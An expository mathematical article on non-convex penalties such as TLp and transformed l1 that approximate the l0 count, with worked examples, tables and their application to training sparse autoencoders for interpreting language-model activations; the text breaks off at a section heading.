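# Non-convex penalties that approximate the ℓ0 count, and their use in learning sparse features

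## Counting active features and why the count is replaced by a penalty

The ℓ0 count of a vector is the number of its nonzero entries, so (0, 4, 0, −1) has a count of 2. Much work in signal processing, statistics and machine learning looks for vectors that fit some data and have a small count, on the assumption that an explanation with few parts is more likely to be right. Nobody has a fast general method for minimising the count, so people usually minimise a penalty instead, to which each entry adds an amount that grows with its size. The standard penalty is the sum of the entries' absolute values. It is convex, so a search that can find no improvement nearby has found the best value. Non-convex penalties lack this guarantee, but they are closer to the count because the amount each entry adds levels off as the entry gets large.

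Sparse coding writes a vector y as Ax, where the matrix A has more columns than rows and x has as few non-zero entries as possible. A is called the dictionary, its columns are directions, and the entries of x are the amounts of each direction in y. Because there are more unknowns than equations, if one solution exists there are infinitely many, and sparsity is the extra information used to pick one. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) states the underlying assumption that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation, and credits Olshausen and Field (1996) with first turning it into features that are mostly zero.

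*Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) contains an example small enough to do by hand. The dictionary has the rows (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and y is (1, 1). Every solution has the form (t, 1 − 3t, t) for some number t. At t = 0 this is (0, 1, 0), with a count of 1. At t = 1/3 it is (1/3, 0, 1/3), with a count of 2, and everywhere else the count is 3. Since y was computed from (0, 1, 0), minimising the count gives the right answer.

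### Sparse autoencoders

A is given in that example, but not in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a neural network by breaking its internal values into parts. Single neurons are the obvious parts to examine, but they are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They guess that the network stores more features than it has neurons, each as its own direction (the superposition hypothesis). If so, an activation vector (the list of values in one layer on one input) is a sparse sum over an unknown dictionary.

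A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary and the codes together. Write y for the activation vector and x for its code, as above. The encoder computes

x = ReLU(W(y − b) + c),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and the decoder computes the reconstruction ŷ = Ax + b. Gradient descent adjusts W, A, b and c to lower the loss

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ P(x)

averaged over a large sample of activation vectors. The left term is the squared reconstruction error, P is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty weighs. An entry of x is a feature value, and the feature is active on an input if that value is above zero.

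The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) went up to 16 million directions on GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs of a more ordinary size for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Those for the smallest model have about 16,000 or 65,000 directions, with a target of 80 or 160 active per input.

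There are two reasons to require so few active features. First, without sparsity the problem has no unique solution. If A and x reproduce y, then so do AM and M⁻¹x for any invertible matrix M, and the columns of AM can be arbitrary mixtures of the columns of A. Most such mixtures make a sparse code dense, so requiring sparse codes rules them out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the intuitive reason why a sparsity penalty can turn an arbitrary set of directions into candidate features. Second, a person can read through 80 active features but not 16,000.

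Some evidence suggests that sparser codes are also easier to explain feature by feature. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), SAEs of two common types scored lower on an automated interpretability test with 128 active features than with 32. Gao and colleagues found mixed effects. More active features made explanations based on token patterns worse, but made it easier to find features that the researchers had expected in advance, at least until the codes became very dense.

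### Why nobody minimises the count directly

*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) describes the direct method, which is to try every possible combination of zeros in x, check whether the remaining columns can produce y, and keep the solution with the fewest non-zero entries. For 16,000 directions and 80 active features, there are more than 10^200 combinations.

Minimising the count under linear constraints is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class NP. These are the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists. The huge number of candidates would not by itself prove the problem hard, since a list of a thousand names has far more possible orderings and a computer sorts it at once. *The Geometry and Well-Posedness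 of Sparse Regularized Linear Regression* (2024) notes that the problem stays NP-hard when the entries of x cannot be negative, as is the case for codes produced by a ReLU. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the problem can be much easier for particular dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues argue that the network they study is certainly not solving an NP-hard problem on every input, so a very strong solver might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot use. They consider it an advantage that a single encoder layer is about as powerful as the network's own layers.

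Gradient descent can't minimize the count directly for a different reason: the count's slope is zero almost everywhere. In the three-entry example, the count equals 3 along the whole line of solutions except at two isolated points, where it jumps and has no slope. Similarly, if a small change to an SAE's encoder moves a feature value from 0.40 to 0.39, the count doesn't change, so it adds nothing to the gradient. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore train with a substitute and use the count only to evaluate the result. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, do train on the count. Their JumpReLU method estimates how the count's average over many inputs changes with a learned threshold.

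### The ℓ1 penalty and shrinkage

The usual substitute is the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Its slope is 1 at every positive entry, however small, so training keeps pushing a weak feature value down until it reaches zero. Candès and colleagues trace the idea to seismology, where Claerbout and Muir proposed it in 1973. With a known dictionary, minimising ℓ1 under linear constraints is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Under suitable conditions on the dictionary, the solution is also the sparsest one.

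When these conditions fail, minimizing the ℓ1 penalty can give the wrong vector. In the three-entry example, the correct vector (0, 1, 0) has an ℓ1 penalty of 1, but (1/3, 0, 1/3) has a penalty of only 2/3, so minimization gives the wrong one. This happens because the ℓ1 penalty depends on the size of the entries. One entry of 10 has the same penalty as ten entries of 1, although the counts are 1 and 10.

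Even when ℓ1 picks the right entries it gets their values wrong. Take a single coefficient, with data y and the objective

½(y − x)² + λ|x|.

For positive x the derivative is x − y + λ. Setting it to zero gives x = y − λ if y is above λ; for y between 0 and λ the best x is 0. With y = 3 and λ = 0.5, the best x is 2.5. The total there is 1.375, made up of 0.125 for the misfit and 1.25 for the penalty, while the perfect fit x = 3 gives a total of 1.5, all of it penalty. Under the count, with the same λ, x = 3 gives a total of 0.5, and moving to 2.5 would add misfit without reducing the count.

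This pull on entries that should stay large is called shrinkage. The SAE loss has no factor of ½, so the shift there is λ/2. In an example from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, a single feature has a true value of 1, and with λ = 1 the autoencoder reconstructs it as 1/2. They also measured shrinkage on real activations by computing the single rescaling factor that would make all of an SAE's reconstructions fit best. The ℓ1 autoencoders' reconstructions were too small, and the bias grew with λ, so shrinkage is worst in the sparsest codes.

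When the dictionary A is learned, training can lower the loss without making the features sparser. Halving every feature value and doubling every column of A halves the ℓ1 penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the count of active features unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding each column of A at length 1.

### Penalties between ℓ1 and the count

The ℓ1 penalty is one member of a large family. A separable penalty is a sum of one scalar function applied to each entry:

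P(x) = ρ(|x₁|) + ρ(|x₂|) + … + ρ(|x_N|).

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Two-Parameter Penalty*, require ρ to be continuous, concave and strictly increasing, with ρ(0) = 0 and ρ(1) = 1. The choice ρ(t) = t gives ℓ1. The count would need a ρ that jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as t leaves zero. Such a ρ is not continuous, but functions that meet the requirements can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Shape parameters control how ρ curves, while λ scales the whole penalty without changing ρ. The exponent is the only shape parameter in ρ(t) = t^p, with p between 0 and 1, whereas the TLp penalty, which Li and colleagues introduce, has two.

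A concave penalty helps in the cases where ℓ1 failed. With p = 1/2, the penalty is about 3.2 for one entry of 10 and still 10 for ten entries of 1. In the three-entry example, it is 1 for (0, 1, 0) and about 1.15 for (1/3, 0, 1/3), so the correct vector now has the smallest penalty. The same is true in this example for any p below about 0.63.

The same example shows the drawback of a non-convex penalty. Between the two vectors, the p = 1/2 penalty peaks at about 1.53, at t = 4/21. A search that starts at a larger t and only moves downhill ends at (1/3, 0, 1/3), the wrong vector, where no small step lowers the penalty further. Candès and colleagues warn that the closer their logarithmic penalty comes to the count, the more likely their algorithm is to get stuck in a bad local minimum.

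Replacing the count with a non-convex penalty does not remove the worst-case hardness. *On the Hardness of the L1-L2 Regularization Problem* (2024) proves that minimising the difference between the ℓ1 norm and the Euclidean norm under linear constraints is NP-hard, and *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* (2015) considers concave penalties more generally. Unlike the count, a non-convex penalty gives an optimiser a slope to follow, but there is no guarantee about the solution it reaches.

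### Comparing codes, and the question about features

Researchers compare SAEs on reconstruction error and L0, the ℓ0 count of the code averaged over inputs. They measure reconstruction error either as squared error or as how much the language model's predictions worsen when ŷ replaces y. Each trained SAE gives one point, and training several with different λ gives a curve. More active features nearly always lower the error, so it makes little sense to compare errors at different L0, and the usual claim is that one method's curve lies below another's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report in this way that their gated SAE, whose encoder computes separately whether a feature is active and how large it is, needs about half as many active features as an ℓ1 SAE for comparable fidelity.

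The goal is to find better features, which a better curve does not guarantee. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited directions and one active feature per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every possible activation vector, but it would explain nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering the true underlying structure as a separate outcome from minimizing the loss. The question for non-convex penalties is therefore whether approximating the count more closely produces better features or only a lower error for the same L0.

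A penalty that stops shrinking large values will lower the reconstruction error even if the dictionary stays the same. To test this in the gated-SAE experiments, the researchers froze the directions of an ℓ1 SAE and retrained only the scale and offset of its feature values. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated SAE, which they read as a sign that the gated SAE had learned better directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from a similar test on a toy network, where refitting the sizes of the active features raised them by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of the ℓ1 SAE's reconstruction gap. The gated-SAE test probably deserves more weight for practice because it used activations from a real language model, though one with only one layer.

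One advantage of the toy network is that its true features are known. It squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal counted one of these 22 as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. The comparison method is TopK, which has no penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values.

| Method | L0 | Squared error | Share of features recovered |
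|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, λ = 0.003 | 14.68 | 0.00309 | 0.15 |
| ℓ1, λ = 0.01 | 10.69 | 0.00334 | 0.23 |
| ℓ1, λ = 0.03 | 7.90 | 0.00515 | 0.27 |
| ℓ1, λ = 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.01427 | 0.77 |
| TopK, 13 kept | 12.92 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |
| TopK, 9 kept | 8.99 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| TopK, 4 kept | 4.00 | 0.01064 | 1.00 |

The setting with the lowest error in the table also has the worst recovery. With 9 features kept, TopK has less than a fifth of the error of the ℓ1 runs on either side of it in L0 (10.69 and 7.90), but it recovers no more of the features than they do. TopK recovers more than ℓ1 only at about 4 active features, where it scores 1.00 against 0.77. Each input to the toy network activates 1.6 of the 32 features on average, so the codes with 9 or 13 active entries were much too dense, and getting L0 roughly right seems to have mattered more than the method. This is a single-author preprint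 with three training runs per setting, and Bal did not try a non-convex penalty.

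## The TLp penalty and its two shape parameters

To approximate the count more closely than ℓ1 does, a penalty has to rise quickly near zero and then level off. The TLp penalty of Li and colleagues has one shape parameter for each: p mainly controls the rise and a mainly controls the levelling off. An entry t contributes

ρ(t) = (a+1)|t|^p / (a + |t|^p),

where a is any positive number and p is above 0 and at most 1. For every a and p, ρ(0) = 0 and ρ(1) = 1, and as t grows ρ(t) approaches a + 1 without reaching it. The factor a + 1 in the numerator is only there to make ρ(1) equal 1.

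The case p = 1 came first. Nikolova studied the function bt/(1 + bt) in 2000, and Lv and Fan rescaled it to the formula above with p = 1 in *A Unified Approach to Model Selection and Sparse Recovery* (2009). Zhang and Xin applied it to signal recovery in *Minimization of Transformed L1 Penalty* (2014), under the name transformed ℓ1, or TL1. Li and colleagues obtained TLp by replacing |t| in TL1 with |t|^p.

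Lv and Fan read TL1 as a weighted average of the count and the ℓ1 penalty. The same reading works for any p:

ρ(t) = [|t|^p / (a + |t|^p)] · 1 + [a / (a + |t|^p)] · |t|^p.

The two brackets are weights that sum to 1. The first multiplies 1, the amount the count would add, and the second multiplies |t|^p, the amount the ℓp penalty would add. The weights depend on the size of the entry and are equal where |t|^p = a. With a = 0.1 and p = 1, the count has a weight of 0.91 for an entry of 1 and 0.09 for an entry of 0.01.

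As a goes to 0, all the weight for every non-zero entry shifts to the count, so TLp approaches the ℓ0 count. As a goes to infinity, the weight shifts to |t|^p, so TLp approaches the ℓp penalty, which is ℓ1 if p = 1. TLp also approaches the count if p goes to 0 with a held fixed, because |t|^p then goes to 1 for every non-zero t, and so does ρ(t).

### What each parameter changes

For positive t the slope of the penalty is

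ρ′(t) = a(a+1)p t^(p−1) / (a + t^p)².

Near zero, ρ(t) is roughly ((a+1)/a) t^p. When p = 1, the slope at zero is therefore (a+1)/a, which is 2 for a = 1 and 11 for a = 0.1. The slope at zero is infinite for any p below 1. The slope falls to zero as t grows, for every a and p.

The table shows the contribution of a single entry at five sizes. The last column gives the size at which an entry contributes one half.

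| Penalty | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Upper limit | Contributes ½ at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | none | 0.5 |
| ℓp, p = 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 | none | 0.25 |
| TLp, a = 1, p = 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 | 1.82 | 2 | 0.33 |
| TLp, a = 1, p = 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1 | 1.52 | 2 | 0.11 |
| TLp, a = 0.1, p = 1 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.1 | 0.083 |
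| TLp, a = 0.1, p = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.1 | 0.007 |
| ℓ0 count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

Lowering a from 1 to 0.1 reduces the upper limit from 2 to 1.1, while changing p does not affect it. For very small entries, p matters more. Starting from a = 1 and p = 1, a tenfold cut in a raises the contribution of an entry of 0.001 about fivefold, while halving p raises it about thirtyfold. The parameters' effects overlap somewhat, since a smaller a also makes the penalty steeper near zero and a smaller p also slows its growth for entries above 1.

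The slope at large t determines how much a penalty shrinks large entries. At t = 10 the slope is 1 for ℓ1, about 0.16 for ℓp with p = 0.5, and about 0.017 for TL1 with a = 1. For large t the TLp slope falls off like t^−(1+p), so p = 1 shrinks very large entries the least. With a = 0.1 and t = 10 the slope is 0.0011 for p = 1 and 0.0016 for p = 0.5. Both slopes are tiny, so the extra shrinkage of large entries from a small p is minor compared with what it adds near zero.

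A penalty that fits the count more closely bends more sharply, which makes it harder to minimise. Lv and Fan measure the bend by the largest value of −ρ″, which they call the maximum concavity. For TL1 it is 2(1/a + 1/a²), which is 0.22 for a = 10, 4 for a = 1 and 220 for a = 0.1. When p is below 1, the maximum concavity is infinite because −ρ″ grows without bound as x approaches zero. In the one-coefficient problem with misfit ½(y − x)², the second derivative of the misfit is 1, so the total is no longer convex over x > 0 once λ times the maximum concavity exceeds 1. For a = 0.1, this happens when λ exceeds about 0.0045.

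### The miscount of an entry

For a non-zero entry the count adds 1 and TLp adds ρ(t). The difference is

1 − ρ(t) = a(1 − |t|^p) / (a + |t|^p).

TLp undercounts nonzero entries smaller than 1 in magnitude and overcounts entries larger than 1. The overcount per entry is at most a, but the undercount approaches 1 for tiny entries, however small a is. No choice of a and p makes TLp accurate for entries of all sizes. Shrinking them only moves the region of bad undercounting closer to zero.

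One number describes where this region lies. Setting ρ(t) = ½ gives 2(a+1)|t|^p = a + |t|^p, and therefore

|t| = (a/(2a+1))^(1/p).

We call this the half-count magnitude. For a = 0.1, it is about 0.083 when p = 1 and about 0.007 when p = 0.5. For ℓ1 it is 0.5. Because a/(2a+1) is less than ½ for any finite a, TLp then has a smaller half-count magnitude than ℓp with the same p.

TLp approximates the count well when a vector has no small nonzero entries. For example, the vector (0, 4, 0, −1) has a count of 2, an ℓ1 penalty of 5 and a TLp penalty of 2.07 for a = 0.1 and p = 1. TLp is less accurate when there are many small entries. A code with 80 entries of 1 and 1,000 entries of 0.001 has a count of 1,080 and an ℓ1 penalty of 81. With a = 0.1, its TLp penalty is 91 for p = 1 and 344 for p = 0.5.

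Whether 1,080 is the right value for the example code depends on whether its thousand small entries are noise. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, argue that the count suits few practical situations because it treats an infinitesimal entry like a large one, and that it is completely inappropriate when there is noise. By that argument, if the small entries are noise, the TL1 value of 91 describes the code better. But a penalty also has to remove such entries during fitting, and a value near the count helps with that. Setting the thousand entries to zero lowers the TLp penalty by 264 with p = 0.5 but by only 11 with p = 1, so TL1's insensitivity to small entries also makes it less able to remove them.

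### Why the scale of the entries matters

All of these sizes are relative to 1, the point where ρ equals 1, and nothing in the data makes 1 a special size. Multiply every entry by a positive number c. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by c^p gives

ρ(ct) = (a+1)|t|^p / (a/c^p + |t|^p).

Apart from a constant factor, this is TLp with a replaced by a′ = a/c^p. The factor, (a+1)/(a′+1), is the same for every entry, so changing λ can cancel it, and under exact linear constraints it doesn't affect which vector minimizes the penalty. Making all entries ten times larger is therefore equivalent to dividing a by 10 if p = 1, or by about 3.2 if p = 0.5. For instance, TL1 with a = 1 applied to entries measured in millimetres behaves like TL1 with a = 0.1 applied to the same entries in centimetres.

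A value of a is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of the entries. Rescaling the entries by c > 0 leaves the count unchanged and multiplies ℓp by c^p, so under exact linear constraints the choice of units can't change which solution minimizes either one. It can change which solution minimizes TLp, though a smaller p makes TLp less sensitive to units.

Zhang and Xin say the lack of this scaling property is an obstacle to their recovery proof. They get around it by dividing the measurements y by a constant large enough that some known solution, divided by the same constant, has a penalty of at most 1. Li and colleagues do the same in their recovery theorem for TLp. By the rule above, shrinking the entries is equivalent to raising a. For a solution with 80 non-zero entries, the largest of size 1, and with a = 0.1, Li and colleagues' formula for the constant makes the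 effective a at least 87 in the original units. At that value TLp is almost the ℓp penalty for entries of ordinary size, so the theorem applies to a penalty much further from the ℓ0 count than TLp with a = 0.1.

Halving all feature values and doubling the columns of a learned dictionary halves the ℓ1 penalty, but it reduces the TLp penalty by less while the entries are large. With a = 0.1 and p = 1, an entry of 1 that shrinks to 0.5 still contributes 0.92. The reduction grows once the entries get small, so learning a dictionary with TLp still requires fixing the length of the columns.

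### Which properties of a sparsity measure TLp has

Dependence on scale is one of several properties on which measures of sparsity differ. Hurley and Rickard list six that they consider desirable and check fifteen common measures against them. Four of the six come from economics, where Dalton proposed them, or a close variant, for measuring the inequality of wealth. A vector is sparse when a few entries make up most of the total, much as wealth is unequal when a few people own most of it. Hurley and Rickard choose each measure's sign so that a higher value means a sparser vector, which for TLp means using −P(x). The entries are sizes, so they are never negative.

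| Criterion | Requirement | Number of zeros | TLp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving some size from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity | fails | holds |
| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by the same positive number changes nothing | holds | fails |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same positive amount to unequal entries lowers sparsity | fails | holds |
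| Cloning | Joining the vector to a copy of itself changes nothing | fails | fails |
| Bill Gates | Once an entry is large enough, making it larger raises sparsity | fails | fails |
| Babies | Appending a zero raises sparsity | holds | fails |

TLp is not among Hurley and Rickard's fifteen measures, but we can work out which of their six criteria it satisfies. Robin Hood holds because ρ is strictly concave. It is steeper at the smaller entry, so moving some magnitude there from a larger entry raises the smaller entry's contribution by more than it lowers the larger one's. Rising Tide holds because ρ is increasing. The other four fail because scaling up a vector raises its penalty, copying it doubles the penalty, making one entry larger raises the penalty, and appending a zero leaves the penalty unchanged. Hurley and Rickard find the same pattern for the ℓp measure with p below 1 and for a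 measure built from the hyperbolic tangent. The ℓ1 penalty satisfies only Rising Tide.

TLp approximates the count but meets neither of the criteria that the count meets. Part of this mismatch is due to convention, because Hurley and Rickard measure ℓ0 sparsity by the number of zeros, which rises when a zero is appended. The number of non-zero entries stays the same, so the count would fail Babies too if it were defined that way. The rest of the mismatch is real, but it shrinks as a decreases. Their standard test for Robin Hood compares (0, 1, 3, 5) with (0, 2, 3, 4), where the second vector should be less sparse. Both have three non-zero entries, so their counts are equal. The TL1 penalty of the second vector is higher by 0.27 for a = 1, by 0.042 for a = 0.1 and by 0.0045 for a = 0.01. TLp formally satisfies Robin Hood at all these values, but when a is small the criterion has almost no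 influence on which large entries a fit produces.

The same property is stronger for small entries, where sparse methods depend on it. Under TL1 with a = 0.1, one entry of 1 contributes 1 to the penalty, while two entries of 0.5 together contribute 1.83.

The failures on Cloning and Babies matter little when every code has the same length, as with a fixed dictionary. The failure on Scaling is more serious, for the reasons above. Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index, a standard statistic of income inequality, satisfies all six criteria. It weights each entry by its rank in the vector, so it is not a separable penalty. Hurley and Rickard judge measures of sparsity, and a good measure need not be convenient to minimise as a penalty.

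### The relaxation degree

Li and colleagues propose the relaxation degree to measure how close a penalty is to the count, which none of the six criteria does. It is the distance from the origin to the unit level set, the set of vectors with P(x) = 1, along the diagonal where all entries are equal. A smaller distance means a penalty closer to the count. In two dimensions, the ℓ1 level set is a diamond with corners at distance 1 on the axes. Every penalty with ρ(1) = 1 has the same four corners, and a concave ρ pulls the sides in towards the axes. For the count itself, every point on the diagonal except the origin already has the value N, so the distance would be zero.

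To compute it for TLp, set every entry to the same positive size τ. The penalty equals 1 when Nρ(τ) = 1, that is, when

N(a+1)τ^p = a + τ^p, so τ^p = a / ((a+1)N − 1).

A vector with N entries of τ has length √N·τ, so the relaxation degree is

√N · [a / ((a+1)N − 1)]^(1/p).

The relaxation degree falls when either a or p falls. As a goes to infinity, it approaches N^(1/2 − 1/p), the value for ℓp, which is 1/√N for ℓ1. A concave ρ with ρ(0) = 0 and ρ(1) = 1 lies on or above the straight line between those points, so its relaxation degree is at most that of ℓ1, and strictly smaller if ρ is strictly concave. Strict concavity also gives the Robin Hood property, and Li and colleagues connect the two in their analysis.

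They compare TLp at N = 512 with a similar penalty that applies the exponent after the TL1 formula, so an entry t contributes [(a+1)|t| / (a+|t|)]^p. This ℓp-of-TL1 penalty has the relaxation degree a√N / ((a+1)N^(1/p) − 1). The table below gives their four values for p = 0.7, and the rest follow from the formulas.

| Penalty | Relaxation degree at N = 512 |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.044 |
| TL1, a = 1 | 0.022 |
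| TL1, a = 0.1 | 0.0040 |
| ℓp, p = 0.7 | 0.0030 |
| ℓp-of-TL1, a = 5, p = 0.7 | 0.0025 |
| TLp, a = 5, p = 0.7 | 0.0024 |
| ℓp-of-TL1, a = 1, p = 0.7 | 0.0015 |
| TLp, a = 1, p = 0.7 | 0.0011 |
| ℓp, p = 0.5 | 0.000086 |
| TLp, a = 1, p = 0.5 | 0.000022 |

Li and colleagues conclude that TLp is closer to the ℓ0 count than ℓp-of-TL1 with the same a and p, though the difference is hard to see in plots of the two-dimensional level sets. For large N, the ratio of the two relaxation degrees is about (a/(a+1))^(1/p − 1). This is 0.92 for a = 5 and 0.74 for a = 1, so the advantage is small unless a is small.

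The conclusion holds only for small entries. As t grows, ℓp-of-TL1 levels off at (a+1)^p and TLp at a + 1. With a = 5 and p = 0.7, these limits are about 3.5 and 6, so ℓp-of-TL1 is much closer to the count for large entries. The relaxation degree doesn't reflect this because it depends on ρ only at the size where an entry contributes 1/N. For TL1 with a = 1 and N = 512, that size is about 0.001. The half-count magnitude is the size at which an entry contributes ½, so it describes larger entries.

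Comparisons made in the plane can be badly wrong in high dimensions, because 1/N shrinks as N grows. In a companion paper with the same main title, Zhang and Xin describe TL1 with a near 1 as similar to ℓp with p = 0.5, and their plots of level lines in the plane support this. At N = 2 the relaxation degrees are similar, 0.47 and 0.35, but at N = 512 they differ by a factor of about 256. This happens because the slope at zero is 2 for this TL1 penalty and infinite for ℓp, a difference that matters more for smaller entries.

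### Holding the relaxation degree fixed

Since a and p both lower the relaxation degree, many pairs give the same value. Li and colleagues solve the formula for a. For a target relaxation degree d, write r = d/√N. Then

a = (N−1)r^p / (1 − N r^p),

provided that N r^p is less than 1. Someone tuning the penalty can choose d and then vary only p, with a following from the formula. This replaces a search over all pairs by a search along a curve, although d itself still needs a value.

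The penalties on such a curve differ greatly. The table lists points along the curve for N = 256 and d = 0.0042, one of the values that Li and colleagues test. In the last row, the formula for a diverges and TLp becomes ℓp.

| p | a | Upper limit of ρ | Half-count magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 1.07 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
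| 0.673 | infinite | none | 0.36 |

The half-count magnitude rises almost sixfold from the first row to the last and the upper limit disappears, while the relaxation degree stays the same. For entries of moderate or large size, the TL1 penalty in the first row is much closer to the count than the ℓp penalty in the last. Even so, when Li and colleagues tested five points on this curve with random matrices, with p from 0.7 to 0.9, the recovery rates were all between 75% and 84%. They take this as support for using the relaxation degree as an empirical indicator within the TLp family.

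### Two penalties with equal relaxation degree and different answers

Li and colleagues also give a counterexample which shows that the relaxation degree cannot determine recovery by itself. It has N = 3 and compares

ρ₁(t) = √t and ρ₂(t) = 4t/(1 + 3t).

The first is ℓp with p = 0.5. The second is TL1 with a = 1/3, which can be seen by multiplying its numerator and denominator by 1/3. Both equal 1/3 at t = 1/9, so three entries of 1/9 give a total penalty of exactly 1 under either one. Both also have a relaxation degree of √3/9, about 0.19.

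The dictionary has the rows (1, −9, 0) and (1, 0, −9), and the true vector is (−9, 0, 0). Adding any multiple of (9, 1, 1) leaves the measurements unchanged, so the solutions are (9τ − 9, τ, τ) for any τ. At τ = 0 this is the true vector, with a count of 1, and at τ = 1 it is (0, 1, 1), with a count of 2. Only these two vectors can minimize either penalty, because both penalties are concave in τ between them and all three entries grow in magnitude outside that range.

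| Vector | Count | Square-root penalty | TL1, a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−9, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 9/7 ≈ 1.29 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The square-root penalty gives the wrong vector a lower value than the right one, while TL1 ranks them correctly. The two functions agree at 1/9 and at 1, but at 9 the square root is 3 and TL1 is close to its limit of 4/3. The rankings differ because of how the penalties treat a large entry, which the relaxation degree does not measure.

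TL1 succeeds partly because of the size of that entry. If the true vector is (−s, 0, 0), the competitor is (0, s/9, s/9). TL1 with parameter a gives the true vector the smaller penalty only if s is greater than 7a, or 7/3 when a = 1/3. With s = 1 and a = 1/3, the penalties are 1 for the true vector and 2/3 for the competitor, so TL1 fails as well. For the ℓp penalty, the comparison does not depend on s. The true vector has the smaller penalty when 9^p is less than 2, which requires p below about 0.32, so p = 0.5 fails for every s. In this example, TL1 can succeed where the square root fails, but only if a is small enough relative to s.

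The two penalties are also the two ends of a curve of constant relaxation degree. For N = 3 and r = 1/9, the formula for a becomes 2/(9^p − 3), which is 1/3 at p = 1 and grows without bound as p falls to 0.5. Comparing the two vectors along this curve shows that TLp recovers (−9, 0, 0) when 9^p is above 4, or p is above about 0.63. It succeeds with p = 0.7 and a = 1.2, but fails with p = 0.6 and a = 2.7. So equal relaxation degrees can give different answers within the TLp family too. The random experiments may not show this because each success rate averages over 100 trials, and a few adversarial vectors would hardly affect it.

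### Comparing minimisers instead of penalties

The counterexample suggests judging a penalty by the solutions it leads to rather than by how closely its values match the count. *Relax and Follow* (2026) uses ℓ0 Bregman relaxations, a family of continuous, separable, non-convex penalties that meet a strict version of this standard. For suitable choices of the generating function, the misfit plus the penalty has exactly the same global minimisers as the misfit plus λ times the count. Every local minimiser of the relaxed problem is also a local minimiser of the original, and the relaxation removes some of the original's local minimisers.

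TLp does not meet this standard when it is added to a squared misfit. At a minimiser of the ℓ0 problem, the non-zero entries fit the data as well as they can, because changing their size does not change the count. The TLp penalty has a positive slope at every size, so shrinking those entries slightly from that point lowers the total. In the one-coefficient example where ℓ1 shrinks 3 to 2.5, TL1 gives about 2.94 for a = 1 and 2.99 for a = 0.1, which is close to 3 but never equal to it. With exact constraints Ax = y, there is no trade-off between fit and penalty, and TLp can have the same minimiser as the count, as it does for (−9, 0, 0).

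## How each penalty shrinks or keeps a coefficient

The values 2.5, 2.94 and 2.99 that ℓ1 and TL1 give for y = 3 are single points on their threshold functions. For a penalty ρ with weight λ, the threshold function takes a coefficient y and returns the x that minimises

½(y − x)² + λρ(x).

The threshold function is also called the proximal operator. If the columns of a dictionary have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the sparse coding problem splits into a separate one-variable problem for each entry, and the threshold function solves each in one step. For other dictionaries, iterative algorithms apply the function repeatedly. All the penalties below are symmetric, so the formulas are given for positive y, and changing the sign of y changes only the sign of the output.

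### Soft and hard thresholds

Under ℓ1, the soft threshold gives an output of y − λ for y above λ and 0 otherwise. It shrinks every coefficient above λ by λ, regardless of the coefficient's size.

The ℓ0 count adds the same penalty λ for every non-zero x, so the best non-zero choice is x = y, with a total of λ. Setting x = 0 gives a total of ½y². Keeping y is therefore better when y is above √(2λ), a rule called hard thresholding. With λ = 0.5, this rule sets values up to 1 to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

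Comparing x with 0 gives the threshold for the other penalties too. A positive x beats 0 when ½(y − x)² + λρ(x) is less than ½y². Expanding the square and dividing by x turns this into

y > x/2 + λρ(x)/x.

The threshold is the lowest value of the right-hand side over positive x, and the output starts at the x where this occurs. For ℓ1, the right-hand side is x/2 + λ, which is lowest as x approaches 0, so the output grows continuously from 0. For the count, it is x/2 + λ/x, which is lowest at x = √(2λ), so the output jumps from 0 to √(2λ).

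### The two regimes of TL1
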